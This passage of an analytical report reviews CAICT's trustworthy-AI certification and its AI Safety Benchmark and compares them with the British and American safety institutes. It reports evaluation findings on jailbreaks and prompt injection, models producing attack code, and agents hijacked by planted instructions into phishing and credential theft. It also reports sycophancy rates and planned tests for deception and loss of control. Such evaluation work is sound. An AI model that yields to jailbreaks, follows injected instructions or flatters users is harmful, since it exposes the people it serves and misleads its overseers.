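# How foreign analysts have judged CAICT's trustworthy AI and safety evaluation work

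## What is CAICT, and how did foreign analysts first read its trustworthy AI program?

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a government think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees China's telecommunications and electronics industries. It advises the ministry on policy, helps write technical standards, and tests and certifies products. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become a large part of that work. In 2021 CAICT began a voluntary "trustworthy AI" program of tests and certificates, and since 2024 it has run separate safety tests for large models, the AI behind chatbots. Readers outside China know this work mostly through a handful of translators and policy analysts. Some of them hoped early on that CAICT would build the measurement tools for Chinese AI regulation, while others later doubted that its first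 tests had much to do with safety.

### The academy, its alliance and its laboratory

CAICT was formerly called the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research, a name people in the industry still used when New America's *Profile* (2018) introduced the academy to English readers. According to *Profile*, CAICT was a key technical certifier in the trials of China's 5G network, took part in security reviews of network products under the Cybersecurity Law, and oversaw industry alliances for the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). *Profile* describes CAICT as "often low-key" but with "an outsized influence" on the sector. The profile interprets CAICT's white papers (long technical reports on subjects such as blockchain and big data) partly as an attempt by MIIT to gain a role in new technologies that other party and state bodies also wanted to govern.

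CAICT does its AI work through two further bodies. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), launched in October 2017, brings together universities, research institutes and companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. CAICT leads the alliance, which is why the introduction to New America's *Translation* (2019) of an AIIA document called it "pseudo-official". A laboratory inside CAICT, named AI Critical Technology and Applications Evaluation, does the testing. It is an MIIT "key laboratory", a status for research units that work under a ministry's direction.

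CAICT, the laboratory and the alliance are hard to tell apart. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes, treats the laboratory as part of CAICT. An expert told the survey's researchers that the laboratory does technical work managed by CAICT, and every description of its projects they found mentioned CAICT prominently. The laboratory's website is a subdomain of the alliance's. A certificate may carry any of the three names, but CAICT is responsible for it in each case.

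### The analysts

Most of the translations come from DigiChina and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. DigiChina published first through the Washington think tank New America and later at Stanford University. Matt Sheehan wrote about the trustworthy AI program for the think tank MacroPolo and then for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he is now a senior fellow. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI.

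Concordia AI, a social enterprise based in Beijing that writes in English for foreign readers, has closer ties to CAICT. In the first issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, it called itself independent and said that no government funds it. In March 2024, it and CAICT issued a joint call for examples of good practice in managing the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI research institute, also presented the academy's safety benchmark at a forum that Concordia AI organised. These ties make Concordia AI well informed about CAICT, but they are also a reason to read its favourable descriptions of CAICT's work with caution.

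The other analysts also belong to a small circle. The 2024 survey drew its institutions partly from Concordia AI's publications and Sheehan's articles, and both Sheehan and Ding gave feedback on CSET's study of the AIIA. Agreement among these writers counts for something, but less than if they had worked independently.

### One word for safety and security

Foreign analysts all have to deal with the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". Roughly, safety in English concerns accidents and unintended harm, while security concerns attackers and threats to the state. A translator has to choose one, and English readers infer from that choice what sort of document they are reading.

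Translators have differed over whether to render the same Chinese term as "safety" or "security". New America's profile of October 2018 mentioned a CAICT white paper on "AI safety and ethics"; four months later DigiChina published excerpts from what was probably the same paper and called it the "AI Security White Paper". In CSET's translation of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), from another MIIT think tank, the translator noted that "security" was the default wherever the meaning was debatable. Ding writes "safety/security". Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, used "security" for a self-assessment that Chinese rules require of companies, but added that "safety" would also be possible. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter pointed out that official usage had changed too, with "safety" in the authorised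 English text of a major party meeting in July 2024 where translations of some earlier documents had "security".

Chinese leaders have a stock phrase about keeping AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites Sheehan's view that the party has historically used it mainly to refer to national security and sovereign control over the technology, and much less to the technical safety of the systems. An English reader may take "controllable AI" in a Chinese paper to mean a machine that obeys its operators, when the writer may have meant that the country does not depend on foreign chips. Readers can tell which meaning is intended only from the surrounding text.

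### The first translations

CAICT's AI Security White Paper of September 2018 shows why "security" was a defensible translation of *anquan*. The paper uses the word to cover both faulty algorithms and better censorship tools. The excerpts in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) divide the subject into risks, applications and management. The risks include black-box algorithms, biased training data and leaks of personal information, all familiar from Western writing on AI safety, but also threats to the "political system". The applications include censoring online content and monitoring public opinion.

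Gregory Allen, an early American reader, took the paper as one sign that Chinese officials were worried about military AI. His CNAS report, *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), said CAICT had called on the government to avoid AI arms races between countries. In DigiChina's version, that call is a single clause in a list of ethical aims, between making AI more consistent with human values and sharing the wealth it creates, so it is weak support for his point. The conversations with Chinese officials that he also reports are better evidence.

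In the same paper, the team also proposed collections of test samples, a set of testing tools, a pool of expert evaluators and a public platform for "AI security testing and certification". This proposal was closer to what CAICT did later, when it ran a testing and certification business itself.

The alliance took a similar step in May 2019, when it published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline for the AI industry. New America translated all eighteen articles within weeks. Most are general, but in Article 11 the signatories promise to make ethical principles more measurable and to build the capacity to assess them. New America's commentators thought the pledge could become a common starting point for Chinese work on AI ethics, but could not tell whether all the alliance's members would sign a final version.

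In *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, published by CSET, Luong and Arnold (2021) looked up each of the 567 names on the AIIA's membership list. Companies made up 511 of them, which fits the alliance's description of itself as market-driven. But state-owned enterprises and government bodies held nearly half of the vice-chair positions, compared with 9 percent of the ordinary memberships. Luong and Arnold concluded that when the central government's priorities differ from the industry's, the alliance's activities probably follow the government's.

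They also found that the state used the alliance to hand out money. iDeepWise, which won the AIIA's medical AI competition in 2018, received 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and 20 million yuan of investment from a state-backed fund. Luong and Arnold were writing about industrial policy, but the finding matters to anyone relying on CAICT's certificates, because the alliance gives CAICT a ready supply of companies to test and exists partly to promote those companies.

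### The white paper of 2021

In July 2021 CAICT published a white paper on trustworthy AI together with JD Explore Academy, a research unit of the e-commerce company JD. CSET brought out an English version in August. In the preface, CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) presents the task ahead as turning abstract principles into technologies and products. The paper sets out five characteristics of trustworthy AI. They closely resemble the five principles in the second chapter of the alliance's draft pledge from two years earlier:

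| AIIA draft pledge, 2019 (New America's translation) | CAICT and JD white paper, 2021 (Sheehan's translation) |
|---|---|
| Secure/safe and controllable | Reliable and controllable |
| Transparent and explainable | Transparent and explainable |
| Protect privacy | Data protection |
| Clarify responsibilities | Delineation of responsibility |
| Diversity and inclusivity | Diversity and inclusiveness |

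The pledge partly explains these headings. Under the first, humans must be able to supervise a system and take it over promptly. Transparency means developers can describe, monitor and reproduce how a system reaches its decisions. Responsibility means whoever is responsible can be identified quickly when harm occurs. Diversity includes repeated testing so that algorithms do not discriminate by race, gender, age or religion.

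In its short summary of the white paper, CSET stressed the technical and commercial content. It singled out federated learning, in which a model learns from data that stay on separate machines, and differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to hide any one person's records. It also noted proposals for new legislation and commercial AI insurance. CSET (2023) later included the paper among its seven most noteworthy translations of Chinese white papers on the AI industry, which it valued chiefly for what they reveal about Chinese views of China's competitiveness.

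In MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021), published a week before CSET's translation, Sheehan drew three conclusions about what the paper meant for regulation.

Sheehan argued first that the Chinese definition of trustworthy AI largely matches international ones. He wrote that its five characteristics map almost exactly onto a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte and align closely with the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The headings do match, but Sheehan said only that the likeness holds "on face value", and it is harder to know how far it extends below the headings. The preface of the white paper opens with Xi Jinping's October 2018 call to ensure "the security, reliability, and controllability of artificial intelligence", a version of the phrase that Sheehan would later trace to national security.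 The wording "reliable and controllable" could therefore come from both Deloitte and Xi.

Sheehan also concluded that China follows the foreign debate closely. The white paper reviews dozens of initiatives abroad, from the G20's AI principles and White House executive orders to projects at IBM. Sheehan saw a chance to influence Chinese policy. He argued that American criticism of Chinese surveillance gets little hearing in China, but that arguments Americans and Europeans have among themselves about privacy and safety do reach Chinese policy circles. He did not expect this to stop the worst abuses. The five headings had a Chinese precedent in the pledge, which slightly weakens his conclusion, although the pledge's drafters may also have been reading foreign texts. Later evidence supports Sheehan. Slides from a 2025 CAICT report, translated by Ding, cite German research on "jailbreaks" (tricks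 that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and Stanford University's AI Index. Ding judged Chinese scholars and policymakers "very plugged into" the global discussion.

Third, Sheehan expected testing to be central. He based this on both the text and CAICT's actions, since CAICT had launched its first official Trustworthy AI evaluation program in April 2021 and invited companies to submit products. He thought a good benchmark for explainability or robustness might both measure and spur progress in those qualities, as the ImageNet image-recognition contest had done for computer vision. But the concepts were hard to define, and he thought the evaluations would "likely be crude for now".

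Sheehan (2022) gave a fuller account in January 2022 in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, which described three approaches to governing AI, each backed by a different part of the bureaucracy. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, wrote binding rules for online algorithms and had the most power. The Ministry of Science and Technology preferred ethical principles and left companies to supervise themselves. CAICT was building tools to measure and certify AI systems, work that Sheehan considered "in its infancy".

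Sheehan thought the CAC would need CAICT's help. The CAC wanted companies to explain how their recommendation algorithms work, so somebody would have to decide what counts as an explanation, and Sheehan expected the tools or certificates for this to come from CAICT. He also reported that CAICT had issued its first certificates, for facial recognition systems, in November 2021. He thought such certificates might speed up research into how algorithms reach their results or become "bureaucratic rent seeking", in which an agency profits from handing out approvals that do little for anyone else, depending on how technically rigorous they were.

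Sheehan suggested watching whether MIIT's leaders would issue their own policy document on trustworthy AI. In his July 2023 table of notable Chinese AI governance documents, MIIT appeared only as a co-signatory of texts that the CAC had also signed. He described CAICT in that paper as one of several think tanks feeding ideas to the rule-makers. This is some influence, but much less than providing the foundation for a regulatory regime, which he had thought possible in 2022.

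### What the 2021 tests measured

The 2024 survey *Chinese AISI Counterparts* takes a less favorable view of the program, concluding that the 2021 evaluations "appear to have limited relevance to safety". The evaluations fell into three categories. Two of them, "product service testing" and "application maturity", seem mainly to have measured whether a product was useful, for example how well a system translated. The third, "trustworthiness risk evaluation", sounds closer to safety, and many of its headings dealt with content governance. The researchers could not find out what kind of content the testers had in mind.

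That verdict is narrower than it may look because the survey's standard was the work of the British and American institutes, which test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Few tests of commercial software from 2021 would have met that standard. The survey's account of the three categories also does not mention the facial recognition certificates. Still, the finding weakens the more hopeful of Sheehan's two scenarios, in which he imagined benchmarks for robustness and explainability. Testing translation quality is reasonable, but it does not measure robustness or explainability, and the name "trustworthy AI" made the whole program sound more like safety work than much of it was.

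Leading Chinese developers thought CAICT's evaluations were worth their time. According to the laboratory's registration page, 107 products and services from more than 60 companies took part in 2021. By March 2024 CAICT had evaluated more than 60 large models from more than 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu and the start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax. Both counts come from CAICT and its laboratory, and neither shows how many entrants did badly. They can't be used to calculate a growth rate because one counts products and services and the other counts models.

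Several experts told the survey's researchers that companies enter these assessments because a good score helps sell the product. Companies can show it to potential customers as proof of quality. One of the survey's sources is a March 2024 trade-press article about Baidu's cloud division passing CAICT's assessment of knowledge management with large models. Its headline begins "Highest Level!" A company with that motive has good reason to enter a test of how well its product performs, but much less reason to volunteer for one designed to expose dangerous behaviour, unless the results stay anonymous or a regulator requires it.

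## What do CAICT's safety benchmarks measure, and how good are they?

CAICT published the first results from its AI Safety Benchmark for large models in April 2024. The benchmark is now the safety part of Fangsheng, CAICT's general evaluation platform. The first round tested how models respond to sensitive or dangerous questions. Later rounds have covered attacks, computer code and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. CAICT has kept publishing results for more than two years, including some that are unflattering to China's leading developers. But it rarely says which model earned which score, and it does not appear to have published results for some of the most serious risks on its own list.

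### The questions

CAICT built the benchmark with the AIIA's safety governance committee. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes a pool of 400,000 Chinese-language questions in text, images and video, which CAICT had sorted into three categories by August 2024. "Social ethics" covers bias, insults and hatred, public order and morality, physical and mental health, and "AI consciousness", which includes a disputed item on "appeals for rights". "Data security" covers personal privacy and companies' confidential information. "Bottom lines and red lines" covers politically sensitive content and illegal content.

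The phrase "red lines" can mislead foreign readers. In the 2024 benchmark it means content that Chinese law or politics rules out, whereas in international debates about AI it usually means something no system should ever do, such as copying itself without permission. According to Concordia AI, Wei Kai stressed the benchmark's role in assessing red lines and bottom lines when he presented it at the forum in 2024. Listeners who knew only the international usage could have thought that CAICT was testing for loss of control.

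CAICT itself wrote in a November 2025 report, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, that foreign benchmarks tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. The benchmark therefore partly measures how well a model follows Chinese censorship rules. Foreign readers can infer little from a high score on that part about whether the model is safe in any other sense.

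Censorship seems to have played a smaller part in the first published round. CAICT asked eight models 7,343 questions, less than 2 percent of the pool. The twelve categories were personal information, corporate secrets, intellectual property, psychological pressure, "anti-human tendencies", public order and morality, dangerous chemicals, pornography, violence, and bias by ethnicity, religion and gender. None is explicitly political, but "public order and morality" is broad enough to include political questions, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cautions that institutions tied to the party-state may define it differently from institutions in democracies.

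Seven of the eight models were Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Zhipu's ChatGLM3, and the eighth was Llama 2, from the American company Meta. The models had between 6 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). CAICT named the models but did not say which score belonged to which, so readers could not tell whether a low score came from a small model or a careless developer. Five days after CAICT released the results, Ding (2024) described the round in *First results from CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark* as an attempt to build an authoritative benchmark.

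In August 2024 CAICT added attack methods to the tests, including jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model processes. This made the benchmark more useful, because a model that refuses a plainly worded dangerous request may still comply when someone disguises it.

### The two scores

In the first round, CAICT gave each model two scores. The Responsibility Score is the share of questions that the model answers accurately and appropriately. The Safety Score also counts questions that the model refuses to answer.

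Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and gives 70 good answers, 20 refusals and 10 bad answers. Its Responsibility Score would be 70 percent and its Safety Score 90 percent. The table compares it with two other invented models.

| Invented model | Good answers | Refusals | Bad answers | Responsibility Score | Safety Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuses sometimes | 70 | 20 | 10 | 70% | 90% |
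| B: refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| C: never refuses | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70% | 70% |

B has the highest Safety Score, although it is useless. A and C look the same if we consider only the Responsibility Score, although C gives three times as many bad answers. The scores are more informative together. The gap between them is the share of refusals, and 100 percent minus the Safety Score is the share of bad answers.

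Even together, the two scores don't show how harmful the unsafe answers are. A rude remark and a working recipe for a toxic gas each count as one failure. An overall Safety Score of 90 percent could mean that the model fails a few questions in every category, or that it answers nearly every question about dangerous chemicals. Scores for each category would show which is the case.

Refusing may be the best response to a question about making a dangerous chemical, but it lowers the Responsibility Score unless graders count a well-explained refusal as an appropriate answer. The definitions do not specify whether they do, so the score depends heavily on what the grader considers "appropriate", especially for political questions.

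### The tests of 2025

The most informative results so far come from tests of models that write code. In July 2025 CAICT assessed 15 open models, which anyone can download and run. Nine came from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). CAICT rated one model a "controllable" risk, the lowest grade. Three were low risk, nine medium and two high.

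The tests looked both for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malicious software. Concordia AI describes three kinds of task:

- In text-to-code tasks, the tester asks for a program in ordinary language. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. Against more advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time.
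- In code-to-code tasks, the tester supplies a program and asks for a new version. The models resisted malicious rewriting 53.7 percent of the time.
- In code-to-text tasks, the model explains what a program does. CAICT found errors here too, but thought the potential for misuse was lower.

These results are more useful than the 2024 scores because they concern a specific harm and give some idea of how much skill an attacker would need. They do not show how much the models added to what a non-expert could already do. CAICT's own slides from the same year, partly translated in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, mention KawaiiGPT, a black-market hacking tool that had spread on the code-sharing site GitHub and took less than five minutes to install. Measuring what the models added would have required comparing the 32.7 percent with the result for a group of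 non-experts working without the coding models. Producing working attack code is also only one step in a successful attack.

The slides also report a separate test of 15 models for hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods as fact. Every model had a rate above 10 percent, though the rates varied widely. Hallucination matters for safety when people rely on a model for medical or legal advice, but the rate is also an ordinary measure of quality, and developers already have commercial reasons to reduce it.

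Other findings from 2025 are harder to interpret. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They found that 6 percent of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and called this a "new type of content security risk". This is a good point, since a developer may filter a model's final answers but not its reasoning. But the figure depends on what CAICT and Ant Group counted as sensitive. CAICT also reported that a Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200 percent, or tripled, under attacks designed to make it misbehave. Ding's account doesn't include the starting rate, and a tripling from 20 percent would be much more alarming than one from 1 percent.

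### Ding's changing verdict

Ding returned to the benchmark in mid-2025 to see whether CAICT was still updating it. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* compared it with two other Chinese safety benchmarks. The last update to SuperCLUE-Safety was in January 2024, and the last to Flames, from the Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University, was in December 2023. CAICT was releasing new results every quarter, and Ding called its benchmark "the clear standout in terms of regular updates".

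Ding also thought the safety benchmark was shrinking. The round for the last quarter of 2024 still tested nine multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) and seven language models against several kinds of attack. The results for the first quarter of 2025, published that May, covered only hallucination. Items from the first round, such as "inclination for anti-humanity", had disappeared from the published results. Ding repeated this view when he translated the governance slides, where the only safety benchmark results he had found were on hallucination.

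In March 2026 he wrote that he had "wrongly determined" that the benchmark's scope had shrunk, because he had missed the tests of coding models. The mistake was smaller than it sounds, at least in the first of his two reviews. CAICT released the coding assessments in July 2025 but didn't publish the full results until November, so a reader in mid-2025 would have seen little of them.

In *AI Safety in China #26*, Concordia AI wrote that the results published during 2025 covered only hallucination and the security of coding models, which was narrower than the original 2024 framework of twelve categories. Concordia AI is right about breadth, but Ding's correction matters because the coding tests went deeper than anything in the first round. They also addressed a more serious risk than most of the subjects CAICT had dropped, since help with cyberattacks is one of the dangers that people who study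 frontier AI worry about most.

### Version 2.0

CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark on 10 February 2026. It added three dimensions to a framework that already covered content safety, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. "Frontier safety" includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. "Scenario safety" concerns particular industries, such as energy, finance and transport. The third dimension covers agents and the platforms that run them. CAICT had been evaluating agents since April 2024, but the early tests mainly measured how well the agents planned, used tools and suited their users.

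Concordia AI called this the most comprehensive overhaul of the benchmark so far. It also cautioned that the tests CAICT had announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new framework, and that it was unclear to outsiders when CAICT would test for the rest and publish the results. In the announcement, CAICT invited companies to register for evaluations in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. Ding highlighted the announcement's tests concerning coding models, development platforms, AI smartphones, automated testing of agents, and an "AI coding autonomy rate". None of these is obviously a test for deception or loss of control.

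CAICT's results for the first quarter of 2026 covered agents that run on a user's own device. The agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This finding is useful because a benchmark that only checks what a model writes would have missed it.

By early December 2026 CAICT did not appear to have published results from the June and July evaluations, or any results for deception or loss of control. It announces much of its work on the messaging platform WeChat, where notices are easy to miss, as Ding's experience suggests. The latest round to attract press attention tested sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026), a short Chinese news item based on CAICT's announcement, reports that the 26 models gave in to the user 9.4 percent of the time on average,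 and the worst did so 25.5 percent of the time. The average is a poor guide because 14 models were above 10 percent, 11 were below 5 percent, and only one was in between. Some developers seem to have dealt with the problem while others have not, but the item does not name them.

| Round | What CAICT tested | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2024 | 8 language models | Twelve categories of harmful or biased content |
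| Fourth quarter 2024 | 9 multimodal and 7 language models | Resistance to attacks |
| First quarter 2025 | Large models | Hallucination |
| July 2025 | 15 open coding models | Faulty code and help with cyberattacks |
| First quarter 2026 | Agents on users' devices | Harmful content and dangerous tasks |
| Third quarter 2026 | 26 large models | Sycophancy |

Each of these rounds measured something different, so their results cannot show whether Chinese models are getting safer. CAICT would have to repeat the same tests on new models and publish the scores side by side to show that.

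### What outsiders cannot check

Ding's main complaint in 2026 was that CAICT had found serious risks but anonymised most of the results. A business choosing a coding model from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu learns that two of the 15 models tested are high risk, but not which two. Because those two aren't named, their developers also face no public pressure to fix them.

Naming models that score badly might deter companies that enter to win customers. It would also tell criminals which coding models to download. CAICT could reduce this second risk by telling the developer first and publishing the name later, as security researchers often do with software flaws. But a developer cannot recall an open model once people have copied it, so the delay would help less than it does with ordinary software.

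CAICT also does not always need a company's permission to test a model. It can download open models, and Meta probably did not apply to have Llama 2 tested in Chinese. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests Chinese models this way and names them, as CAISI (2026) did with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 within a month of its release. Leaving open models unnamed therefore looks more like CAICT's choice than a condition of testing them. The choice is understandable, because CAICT leads an alliance of the companies it tests.

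Voluntary entry is a bigger problem for closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service. If companies with weak safeguards do not register, the published averages will be too favourable. The 2026 certificates could make this worse, because the public will hear mostly about the successes if poor scores stay anonymous.

Keeping the questions secret is easier to defend. If CAICT released all 400,000, developers could train their models on the answers, and the scores would soon mean very little. But outsiders need to see some of the questions to know what a category measures. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* had to interpret parts of the benchmark from an infographic with two obvious typing errors, and could not determine exactly what the "AI consciousness" items tested. Publishing a few dozen sample questions per category, along with the grading rules, would resolve most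 such doubts without weakening the test much.

Despite these faults, CAICT's tests supply information that the developers mostly do not. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of them, and that only nine of those had the result available by launch. The companies may have run other tests in private. CAICT, by contrast, has published some unwelcome results. It announced that 11 of 15 coding models from three national champions posed a medium or high risk, which a body that wanted only to promote Chinese products would be unlikely to do. But most of CAICT's results are anonymous, so readers can't match them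 to specific models and they don't add to SemiAnalysis's count.

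## How does CAICT compare with the British and American AI safety institutes?

Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes in late 2023. These are government-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. CAICT is one of several Chinese institutions that do parts of the same work. It has published little on the most severe risks, and it cannot stop a company from releasing a model in China, a power that belongs to the internet regulator, the CAC. Foreign officials who want to discuss testing with China therefore have to choose between a testing body such as CAICT, which has little power, and the CAC, a powerful regulator that also runs online censorship.

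### The search for counterparts

In October 2024 Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest published *Chinese AISI Counterparts* through the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. China had not set up an AI safety institute, so they looked for government-linked bodies that did similar work and foreign institutes might talk to. They compared each body's work with the three main functions of the British and American institutes: technical research (including safety evaluations), standards, and cooperation at home and abroad.

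To find institutions, they first read English-language work on Chinese AI governance: Concordia AI's publications, Sheehan's series on regulation and a chapter from a book by the legal scholar Angela Zhang. Then they searched in Chinese on Google and the Chinese search engine Sogou, and finally on government websites. An institution qualified if it had close links to the government and performed at least one of the three functions. If that function made up less than half of its work, the institution needed more than one sign of activity, such as several publications or project announcements.

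Sheehan also commented on the draft. The Chinese-language searches make the survey more than a summary of his and Concordia AI's work, but its rules counted activity rather than quality. Announced projects do not always produce results, and a year after the AIIA announced a "Deep Alignment" project with CAICT in October 2023, Elmgren and Guest could find none from this one. It was supposed to produce a guide and tools for aligning AI with human values.

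In their survey, Elmgren and Guest picked out five institutions as the most promising. They credited CAICT with work on all three functions but recommended it only for discussions of evaluations. The other institution they recommended for evaluations was Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research laboratory. They warned that some contacts could do more harm than good, and that their choices were not a "blanket approval" of cooperation. They also noted in a footnote that nearly all the experts guiding the ethics working group of CAICT's alliance, the AIIA, came from universities with especially close ties to the Chinese military, which is a reason for care in dealing with the alliance.

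A month later, *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, by Elmgren and Guest, gave an example of useful contact. If the British or American institute wanted to discuss how to measure whether AI helps non-experts make bioweapons, people from CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab could speak with some authority about Chinese evaluations. The example suits Shanghai AI Lab better, because the lab's SALAD-Bench benchmark covers help with biological and chemical weapons, whereas the closest category in CAICT's first round was dangerous chemicals. CAICT could probably tell the institutes more about how Chinese companies take part in testing, since it has dealt with dozens of them.

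### Access, subjects and openness

Neither the British nor the American institute was a regulator when the survey came out, and CAICT is not one either. All three needed companies' cooperation to examine closed models in any depth.

The British and American institutes have had better access to models. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered testing new models before release, when a developer can still fix a problem or delay the launch. By contrast, the models CAICT named in its first round were already available, and its 2025 coding tests used models that anyone could download.

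CAICT also differs from the British and American institutes in what it tests. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) says that the British and American institutes test for biological and cyber capabilities that could help an attacker. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the British institute was also developing tests of whether a model could cause harm on its own or escape human control, for example by copying itself to other servers. Elmgren and Guest knew of no other institute doing this in 2024. CAICT and the American institute were therefore both behind the British one on loss of control. CAICT did not add loss of control to its benchmark until 2026.

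CAICT hides most models' scores, and the British institute did something similar in May 2024, when it published results for five models with colours in place of their names. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), names the Chinese models it tests, but naming a foreign company's model is easier than naming one from a domestic company whose cooperation the tester needs.

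### The regulator that can block a model

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to test a public service and submit it to the CAC for review before launch. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* concluded that the CAC would probably make the decision if China ever blocked a model because it could copy itself or help someone make a bioweapon.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets the tests used in this review. They cover bias, privacy, copyright and political content. The February 2024 version also encouraged companies to consider "long-term risks" such as deception and self-replication, but it included no tests for them. The first draft of a more authoritative national standard left that language out. So in 2024 the CAC could block a dangerous model but did not require the tests most likely to reveal one, which the British institute was developing without any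 power to block models.

In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan wrote in 2026 that over roughly two years the CAC had widened its interests beyond political content to include psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of agents. He called MIIT "Tech Support" because it does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules, partly through CAICT.

Analysts disagree about whether foreigners should deal with the CAC. Elmgren and Guest thought it an undesirable partner for the British and American institutes because technical help to a censorship office could contribute directly to human rights abuses. Sheehan considers it the best counterpart for discussing mandatory testing and standards. Their questions differed somewhat, since Elmgren and Guest were looking for partners for technical institutes and Sheehan was suggesting delegates for talks between governments.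 Sheehan concedes that the CAC has little experience of discussing technical matters with foreign officials. He sees this as a general problem in China, where the people best placed to talk to Americans often hold little power.

CAICT is the better choice for discussing test design, but a foreign government would have to ask the CAC what happens to a Chinese model that fails a test.

### Two sets of tests on DeepSeek

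CAISI and CAICT both published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, released CAISI's results that September in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Neither body made the comparison below, and the tests differ in subject and method.

| | CAISI | CAICT |
|---|---|---|
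| DeepSeek models | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Two open coding models, and R1 in a separate test with Ant Group |
| Other models | Four from OpenAI and Anthropic | 13 coding models from Alibaba and Zhipu |
| Tests | 19 benchmarks, some of them private | Faulty code and help with cyberattacks; for R1, sensitive content in its reasoning |
| Main safety results | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models | 11 of the 15 coding models posed a medium or high risk; 6% of R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories |
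| Scores linked to DeepSeek models | Yes | For R1, but mostly not for the coding models |

CAISI also tested whether agents could be hijacked by planted instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. NIST's summary gives only the ratio, not how often the attacks worked.

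Both sets of tests suggest that the safeguards were weak, but their results cannot be compared directly because the two bodies used different requests, attacks and models.

CAISI's results are more useful to a business deciding whether to use DeepSeek, but they are not a neutral example for CAICT to copy. The Trump administration had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". The summary also gives the jailbreak result for DeepSeek's most secure model but combines the American models' results into one figure, so readers can't tell which American model had the weakest safeguards.

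CAISI and CAICT both test models' political content, but training a model to do well on one test would probably make it do worse on the other. CAISI counted how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading, and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. CAICT's benchmark penalises content that is politically sensitive in China. To cooperate, the two bodies would have to leave politics out and concentrate on dangers that both governments recognise, such as cyberattacks.

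CAISI's later work on DeepSeek shows what an outside tester can add. According to DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old, using benchmarks that CAISI had chosen in advance, some of them not public. But the evaluation covered only capability and cost, not jailbreaks or hijacking, so it is more useful for comparing the two countries' progress than for judging whether V4 Pro is safe to use.

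### What CnAISDA changed

In February 2025 China presented its counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at a side event of the Paris AI summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) listed eight member institutions, including CAICT, and reported that a CAICT vice president, Wei Liang, was on the launch programme. Of the five bodies that Elmgren and Guest had recommended, all but TC260 were members or part of a member institution.

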